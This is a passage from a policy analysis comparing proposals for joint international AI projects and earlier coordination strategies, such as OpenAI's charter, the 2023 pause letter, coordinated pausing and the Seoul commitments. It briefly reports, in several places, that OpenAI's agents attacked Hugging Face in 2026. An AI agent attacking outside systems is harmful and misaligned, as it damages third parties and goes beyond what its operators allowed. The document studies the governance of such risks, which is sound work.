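| Security | Highest level before members pool their methods | Isolated site, staff in separate groups | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model | No plan given |
| Access to results | Limited use of the best models, wider use of weaker ones | Members share the benefits | Profits for investors, paid use for other cooperating countries | One version for each country, with equal computing to run it |
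| Outsiders | Surveillance, and a lead in chips and talent | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations | Loss of AI trade for countries that train above 10²⁷ without permission | No ban; the laboratory has to stay ahead |

### Merging in stages

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would start with security, because if laboratories pooled their best methods before they could protect them, a thief could steal them all at once. Members would first design chips and data centres that meet the highest of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation. They would then test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept at each stage, for example a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. They would wait until then to combine their computing power and methods to build systems well beyond human ability.

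No company would have to risk much by moving first. One might contribute 1% of its computing power, a rival might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3%. If the rival stopped there, the first company would have tied up only 3% of its computing power. Brundage would use assurance contracts for larger commitments. But small steps would change little at first, since a company that has contributed 3% can still race with the other 97%. Brundage also leaves open who could sell the results, which the companies' investors would want to know before agreeing to anything.

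American chipmakers pooled some of their research in 1987, when fourteen companies that made about 80% of the country's semiconductors founded Sematech to help them catch up with Japan. The government paid about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. They had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but were reluctant to show rivals their best methods, so Sematech concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that Sematech reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or roughly 9%. The companies probably saved this money by duplicating less of one another's work. Government funding ended in 1996.

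A similar saving would not necessarily slow AI development. If three laboratories did the same basic research once instead of separately, they could spend the savings on training larger models. Sematech's members kept competing throughout. AI companies would also keep competing during the early stages of Brundage's proposal, so the race would end only if they completed the merger.

### An exclusive right to build

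MAGIC would make advanced AI development illegal everywhere else from the start. Its members would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set limit, and would later track AI chips and withhold them from countries that did not sign. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, so enforcement would need the same close control of small groups of chips. The limit would also have to fall as methods improved.

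The project's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would be disconnected from the internet and might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison. The first products would be scientific tools, such as more advanced versions of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Members could share the resulting discoveries at almost no cost.

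In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil argue that MAGIC would bring advanced AI under "democratic oversight". This phrase is hard to interpret without a voting rule. If each country had one vote, a majority of small countries could overrule the United States and China together. If both powers had a veto, either could block a decision to stop.

Governments considered an exclusive project for nuclear technology in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written that March by American officials and scientists, argued that inspectors could not reliably stop countries from making bombs if they ran their own uranium mines and processing plants. It therefore proposed that an international authority should own or manage all the dangerous work and leave the safer uses to individual countries. Inspectors would no longer have to guess what a country intended, because a uranium mine outside the authority's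 control would itself be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its territory.

Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June. The Baruch Plan added that no country could veto punishment for a violation. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin had started a crash programme to build one soon after Hiroshima, so a better-designed plan might have failed too.

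*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that AI lacks even the international agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Brundage thinks AI may still have better prospects, because private companies rather than armies started it and very few firms supply advanced chips. Having so few suppliers would make an exclusive project easier to enforce. But the dispute of 1946 would remain. The leading country wants the controls working before it gives up its lead, while a country that is behind fears the controls will make that lead permanent.

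### Votes in proportion to investment

Intelsat avoided this problem by leaving the Soviet Union out. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. They invested in the system, paid to use it, and received a return on their investment and free access to technical information. Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system, which was estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

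The allies still had some influence, because important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. The extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, to prevent a permanent deadlock over matters such as budgets and launches.

Europe accepted American dominance of Intelsat because it could not build a rival system, and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat's satellites had covered the whole world by 1969, just in time to broadcast the moon landing. Intelsat lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables from the 1980s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

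Forethought's AI version would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders.

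Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the second condition, the need for five other founders, would restrain it.

Forethought adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut them all down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and at least six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. This would protect a stored model well. But a data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, and half the data centres would be on American soil. The founders would have to use their switches before American forces could disable them.

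Satellites were also a fairly easy case for a joint project, because armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications, which let Intelsat concentrate on commercial use. Forethought expects AGI to matter far more to armed forces and acknowledges that this would make the United States less willing to share it.

### A joint US–China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib would include China from the beginning. They argue that a country would give up much more by halting AI than by disarming its nuclear arsenal. It would lose the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI, whereas building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals. But a model is easy to share, because the United States would keep the original when it gave China a copy. If the leader always shared its newest model, neither country could gain a decisive lead.

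A promise to share would not be credible, since either country could hand over a weaker model and keep the best one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore suggest merging two leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into "OpenSeek" and giving it so much money and talent that no secret project could keep up. OpenSeek would adapt each new model separately for the two countries. The countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally, because a country with far more could run far more copies.

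This last condition would reverse American policy, which restricts China's access to advanced chips. Either country could use its copies of a joint model to develop a better one in secret. The proposal also does not stop other companies from developing AI, so the laboratory would have to stay ahead of them all to keep both governments confident enough not to race each other.

### What governments have started

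No government is known to have begun an exclusive joint project by early December 2026. The European Union has made the most use of the name "CERN for AI". Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025) described a €50 billion investment plan as fulfilling the European Commission's promise of a "CERN for AI". EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* uses the same name for a planned virtual institute that would help scientists use AI.

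CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a more ambitious research facility, which would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, funded by the EU, its member countries and private companies. The facility would house its researchers in one place, run up to five separate computing centres, and be open to friendly countries outside the EU. The €100 million for the science pilots is about 0.3% of that budget. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* criticises the Commission for borrowing CERN's name for schemes that fall far short of it.

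In February 2026, the European Commission launched a competition to fund one frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The winner would get up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In June, the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which is to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The project may strengthen Europe's position because anyone will be able to build on the model, but it will add to the number of developers.

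The United States has concentrated on oversight. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the country's new Super Intelligence Force, at its first meeting in October, commissioned a report on AI risks and arranged for someone to set up incident reporting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much closer to sharing inspectors than to merging. They are planning a shared standards body, which 龙 expected to open by early 2027. It would support embedded evaluators and set rules for reporting incidents, but the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself.

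### Power, theft and slow decisions

Whoever controlled a successful joint project could become extremely powerful. With several developers, a government or customer that distrusts one of them can turn to another. Brundage replies that a project can keep the technology in one place while dividing control over it, as countries do when they regulate a monopoly electricity company. Some decisions might go to citizens chosen by lot. Forethought prefers a group of democracies because each would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards.

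The strength of these replies depends on the alternative. An international project would put more limits on its leaders than a project run by one government. But it would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would, as Forethought accepts. A race could also end with one dominant company, so the choice may be between a monopoly with agreed rules and one without them.

A joint project could make theft less likely but more serious. If five developers each have a 5% chance of having a model stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. A single project with the same security would have a 5% chance and could afford better protection. But it would attract the best spies, and they could get the combined methods of all five. Brundage would limit the damage by letting each group of researchers know only part of the work, though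 this would also make it harder for the groups to notice one another's mistakes.

International projects can be very slow. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in about 2016. In 2024, they moved the start of research to 2034. Some delay in building more dangerous AI might be welcome, but slow decisions would also delay fixing security flaws. Intelsat moved faster because a small group signed temporary rules and left the hardest disagreements for later.

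A merger could also discard useful approaches to safety. Suppose five laboratories each try a different method with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 83%. If a merged project pursued only two of the methods, that chance would fall to 51%. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, though this would make secrets harder to protect. The laboratories would still share an employer, and their staff might be less eager than competitors to expose faults in each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had good commercial reasons to look for faults in each other's models.

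### A race with those left out

A joint project may unite some competitors and alarm the rest, leaving fewer but more hostile teams. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as careful as two blocs with an enmity of 1, because both products are 2. In this example, the greater hostility cancels the benefit of having fewer teams.

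This calculation leaves out the project's main defence, a larger lead. Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project could pause for months at a time without losing its lead. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, an outsider with a third of the project's training compute could match its best model after about a year, and one with a tenth after about two years. This assumes outsiders begin with equally good methods and get no more chips. If they stole the project's methods or used AI to speed up their own research, the project would have less time.

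Larger training runs would also produce dangerous systems sooner. Forethought accepts this because it thinks being able to stop and start is worth more than the lost time. That is reasonable only if the project does stop. The largest shareholder might use the lead to go faster instead if it were afraid of China.

A joint project needs to give outsiders a reason not to compete. Under Forethought's proposal, countries that refrain from frontier training would get a share of the profits, use of the models, and a promise that AI will not be used against their sovereignty. Countries that do not refrain would lose access to AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder, and it would have to accept an American majority. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, it might decide that building its own system was safer. Including China would reduce that risk, but would make it much harder to agree on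 military uses and protect secrets.

### When a merger would beat an agreement

Separate developers can slow down sooner and more easily than they can merge. The case for merging is strongest if they cannot detect cheating quickly enough to keep an agreement to slow down from collapsing, because in a joint project, members' staff would work on the same models and see progress as it happened.

That advantage disappears if a member secretly keeps a second project, so a merger also needs outside checks, though they can be simpler. With an exclusive project, inspectors only have to find out whether anyone else is training a large model, whereas under an agreement they have to decide whether each developer's research stays within the agreed limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accordingly combines a US-led partnership of allies with national regulation,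 international inspections and a non-proliferation treaty.

The project's controlling members would also have to want restraint. A cautious developer that has only signed an agreement can still slow its own work, but once it has merged into a joint project, a majority could use its researchers and chips to race. The voting rules would have to let a cautious minority delay a dangerous step without letting a member with a secret project stall the others while it caught up.

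A merged project can reduce the danger that one optimistic developer acts alone, because it replaces several developers' separate decisions with one. Separate developers could gain much the same protection by agreeing to release dangerous models only after a joint decision, so this protection is a weak reason to merge on its own.

Finally, the project would have to be ready in time. Intelsat took two years to get from the American law that authorised it to its first international agreement, and one country already dominated the technology when it started. A merger of today's AI companies would also need permission under competition law and a settlement with their investors. Companies could begin Brundage's first stage, which is work on data centres that are much harder to steal from, without waiting for either. They would need these data centres whether or not they merged.

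## How earlier collective strategies for advanced AI compare

Joint AI projects had supporters before OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI existed. In a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that collaboration could keep developers from sacrificing safety to get ahead. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's guide to that chapter, lists other benefits Bostrom expected, including slower progress, less damage from conflict and a fairer distribution of the gains.

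### Principles and a promise to step aside

Bostrom thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each values resources by their square root, so extra resources matter less to a developer that already has a lot. Half the prize is worth √50, or about 7.1, to each. An even chance of winning all of it is worth 0.5 × √100, or 5, so both would rather share. But once one developer's chance of winning rises above about 71%, it does better by competing. Bostrom also warned that the value of extra resources might fall off less in future, for example if money could buy a longer life. If twice the resources were worth twice as much, a developer with even a slight lead would refuse to share.

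In 2014, however, few people took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate over it. Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a statement, the common good principle, which held that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A developer could endorse this without giving anything up, and it didn't address how fast development should proceed. To make the principle concrete, Bostrom suggested a pledge to share enormous profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues later developed into the Windfall Clause.

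Miles Brundage, commenting for the reading group, doubted that a simple race model fitted AI, because developers may also invest in safety out of self-interest. He added that a secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process.

The common good principle gained wider support in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted principles from a long list of existing views and kept those that at least 90% of the participants supported. The last of the 23 principles in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is almost the same as Bostrom's common good principle. Under the fifth, on avoiding races, developers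 should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and under the twenty-second, AI that improves itself should be subject to strict controls. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, along with 2,300 other people.

The principles did not define the safety standards or appoint anyone to check them. The computer scientist Susan Craw said in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) that cooperation would be difficult to police unless people simply accepted the principle. Elon Musk, who had signed them, said companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them.

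OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, was more specific. TIME reported that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, wrote most of it. OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

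In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team with no enmity towards its rivals has no reason to cut precautions. OpenAI promised to act like such a team towards any rival it considered good enough. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and a company that wants to keep racing can always say that a rival's values aren't good enough.

The trigger is also ambiguous. Suppose three projects are evenly matched and it is certain that one of them will build AGI within two years. If "success" means building it first, each has a one-in-three chance, so the promise would not apply in the kind of close race that worried OpenAI. If it means building AGI at all, all three might qualify at once, and it is unclear from the charter which should then help which. The charter also leaves open whether assistance means lending staff, handing over chips or merging. A promise by one leading company to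 stop competing with another would be an obvious target for an antitrust suit.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise in its charter. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the board, after dismissing Sam Altman, approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic. No public evidence connects the approach to the charter, and Altman returned within days.

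The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, at least on paper. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the state's conditions, including that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, welcomed this as a renewed commitment in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But the group noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI put it in the certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

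Six months later, OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before "proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. However, the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise.

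While OpenAI was making promises about a future rival, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, was trying to get existing rivals to talk. In 2018 and 2019, it brought together people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and several safety groups. In their report on the first meeting, Duettmann and colleagues recommended shared benchmarks and a community of experts who trusted one another enough to coordinate quickly in a crisis. They also suggested turning the race for capabilities into a race for security and predictability.

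In the second report, Duettmann and colleagues wrote that Chinese and foreign developers had no mechanism for reducing risks together, and that several earlier projects on cooperation needed people to run them. Participants in one session proposed that AI chips issue "proof of training" tokens. An unexpected jump in the number of tokens would show that someone was pulling far ahead, so others could press for a pause. The proposal resembled later plans to monitor chips, but it was not worked out in detail.

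The meetings produced no agreement between developers, though they may have helped build the community the first report wanted. Tom Brown, who attended from Google in 2018, later co-founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. But people in such a small field would probably have met anyway.

### The 2023 letter, coordinated pausing and Seoul

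In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all laboratories to pause training of more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The signatories called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the developers did not act quickly.

No leading developer announced such a pause. Two months later, Google said it was training Gemini, its next major model. But no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, so it would have been hard to tell from public products alone whether developers had paused or were still racing. The letter also did not define "more powerful" or specify who would inspect the training.

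Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Supporters of the letter could reply that six months would also have given governments time to prepare inspections, which did not require better models. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 106,000 people have signed the statement. Unlike the six-month pause, the ban would last until its conditions were met, but developers did not adopt it either.

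Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI wanted developers to stop only when they had found a specific danger. Their 2023 proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause their own similar work.
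4. The first developer secures the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, participants would have to avoid releasing frontier models in that form.

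The scheme's four versions, from voluntary pausing to a legal duty, also differ in how a warning reaches rivals. If tests show that one company's model can help people make a dangerous virus, the company can announce the result itself. Where one auditor tests every company's models, the auditor warns the other companies, as its contracts with each company allow. Under the legal version, a regulator could also fine a company that ignored the warning.

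In all but the weakest version, the company that reports the danger falls less far behind its competitors than it would by pausing alone. But false alarms do more harm because they stop everyone. If five developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one needless pause is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33% a year. Cutting the error rate to 0.2% reduces this to 4%, but a test that seldom fails safe models may also pass a larger share of dangerous ones. Alaga and Schuett wanted a high threshold because of false alarms, though they did not propose one or define which models count as similar.

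Companies adopted the second step but not the third. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies describing what each would do if its own models became dangerous. The response to the 2026 breach of Hugging Face illustrates the gap, although the breach was an incident rather than a failed test. OpenAI paused some of its own work, but no rival announced a matching pause.

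Governments tried to get all developers to adopt policies like these. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a policy setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

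The Seoul promise was stronger than the Asilomar principle, but each company chose its own limits and could later change them. About a dozen companies had published policies by the end of 2025. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promise. But no official had the power to rule on whether this was a breach, and the commitments set no penalty for a breach.

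### What developers kept, added and dropped

| Strategy | Who coordinates | What triggers action | What developers share | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good principle, 2014 | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific | The benefits of superintelligence | Nobody | None | Became an Asilomar principle |
| Asilomar race avoidance, 2017 | Researchers | Nothing specific | Safety standards, undefined | Nobody | Bad publicity | Thousands signed; companies kept racing |
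| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI and the rival it joins | A careful rival nears success | Help of an unspecified kind | OpenAI | None stated | Never publicly invoked |
| Foresight meetings, 2018–19 | Researchers and safety groups | Nothing specific | Contacts and research plans | Nobody | None | Reports, but no agreement |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Developers, then governments | The arrival of GPT-4 | A six-month pause | Not specified | A moratorium by governments | No leading developer announced a pause |
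| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Developers, an auditor or the state | A failed safety test | Warnings and a pause | Depends on the version | From bad publicity to fines | Companies adopted only individual policies |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Governments and companies | Risk reaches a company's own limit | A promise to write policies | Mostly the companies | Bad publicity | Many policies; some later weakened |
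| Draft superintelligence treaty, 2025 | US, China and other states | Training above a compute limit | Chip registers and inspections | International inspectors | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | No government has adopted it |
| Amodei's plan, 2026 | Companies, then governments | A much stronger model, for the speed limit | Safety standards and limits | Embedded evaluators | Not yet set | Anthropic began alone |
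| OpenAI's capability limits, 2026 | Developers and society | A model reaches a threshold | Common limits | Not specified | Not specified | No agreed threshold |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies and the president | Applies continuously | Common standards | Auditors the companies choose | None | Signed, with no speed limit |

Bostrom, the Asilomar participants and OpenAI all worried that competition would leave too little time for safety, as Amodei does now. Most strategies since 2018 also make restraint conditional. OpenAI's charter based the condition on the odds that another company would succeed within two years. Later strategies base it on something a developer can observe in its own models, such as a failed test or a large jump in ability, which is much easier to measure.

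Researchers had suggested most of the main additions earlier. *Coordinated Pausing* discussed giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings, and Anthropic first put a team of outsiders inside the company in 2026. The Asilomar participants asked for strict controls on self-improving AI when it was still hypothetical. Anthropic now requires itself to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a major obstacle three years before the companies asked for legal protection.

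Such requests suggest that the talks have become more serious, because a company needs an exemption when it is considering an agreement that could delay a rival's product, not when it endorses a principle about the common good. A company may also request one only to make officials think it is considering such an agreement.

The leading companies have largely dropped the idea that one careful project should finish first with everyone else's help. Hassabis's plan for a merger still has admirers, and researchers continue to design joint projects, but none of the companies' 2026 proposals would have a developer give up its place to a rival. Desmarais reported that in April Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. This is a real objection to the old promise, since a single project with everyone's help would be very powerful, but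 it also suits a company that no longer wants to help a competitor.

The promise also assumed that rivals could recognise a trustworthy leader. Amodei, the charter's main author, left OpenAI with Anthropic's other founders within three years of the charter's publication. If he preferred to start another company, it is hard to imagine several companies agreeing on which of them deserves assistance.

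### Visible risks or a lead to protect

The companies say they are calling for restraint because the dangers have become visible. Amodei's change of mind fits this explanation well. He rejected the 2023 pause, then supported pacing after AI began to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The remedies also match the new evidence, since embedded evaluators can examine the training that produces behaviour like the agents' attack, and a wait between generations directly addresses automated research. State legislators, who do not sell models, reached similar conclusions.

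Sceptics argue instead that the leaders now have an advantage to protect. In 2023, a pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI and let its competitors catch up. Musk signed the letter the month he incorporated xAI. Common speed limits in 2026 would suit the leaders better, because the limits would also apply to followers once they reached the frontier. In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic described the main task as "to avoid squandering our advantage".

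Protecting a lead does not seem to fully explain why AI companies support limits. If it did, OpenAI should have wanted them most in 2023, when it was furthest ahead. That May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever did suggest that developers might agree to cap how much frontier capabilities grow each year, but OpenAI did not adopt a cap itself. In 2026, with three companies close together at the top, OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic postponed its next large run. A company acting only to protect its position would be more likely to demand limits on others than to delay its own work first. However, these delays were short, and a company can also gain from looking responsible.

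Self-interest better explains which remedies disappeared. In 2018, OpenAI was a small non-profit organisation and had little to lose by promising to help a more successful project. By April 2026, according to Desmarais, Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI. Stepping aside would then have meant abandoning investors as well as a research programme. Bostrom's argument for starting early would predict this change, since it holds that companies are most willing to share the gains before they think they can win them.

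Visible risks explain much of the timing and design of the new proposals, while the leaders' interests help explain why they would rather slow down together than let someone else win. The two causes are hard to separate completely because the same improvement in AI made the systems more dangerous and the companies more valuable.

### Lack of will or lack of verification

People also disagree about why the earlier strategies achieved so little. One view is that developers did not want restraint enough to make sacrifices for it. The best evidence for this view comes from steps a company could have taken alone and in public. OpenAI did not need to inspect a rival's computers to explain how it would choose a project to assist, but it has published no procedure in more than eight years. The Seoul signatories likewise did not need inspectors to set firm limits and keep them.

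A shared auditor was also feasible in 2023. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that ARC Evals, now called METR, had already tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. The two companies could have let it warn each of them when the other's model failed. Alaga and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities, though agreeing with this in a survey is much easier than stopping a profitable product.

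The other view is that even willing developers could not rely on one another. Craw raised the problem of policing cooperation in 2017. In 2023, nobody outside the companies could have confirmed that they were observing the pause the letter requested. An unverified promise from a company that would gain a lot by breaking it may not provide the two-thirds confidence that pacing requires in the assurance game.

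The failures alone don't show which view is right, because unchecked promises would be expected to fail under either one. Rivals' behavior once checks exist is better evidence. METR's team has been working inside Anthropic since October 2026, yet neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have matched the wait that Anthropic adopted the following month. This suggests that a lack of verification was not the only obstacle, but the evidence is weak so far because only a few weeks have passed, Anthropic withheld much of what METR saw, and Anthropic still has no comparable view of its rivals.

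If promises like those made in Seoul were unreliable mainly because no one could verify them, embedded evaluators could make them much more reliable. If the will to keep them was missing, evaluators would mostly document the race, and developers would slow down only if racing had worse consequences for them. Of the strategies in the table, only the legal version of coordinated pausing and the draft treaty set a definite penalty for a breach, and no government has adopted either. The measures companies have accepted rely on inspection and reputation, which may be enough in an assurance game but would leave a prisoner's dilemma largely unchanged.
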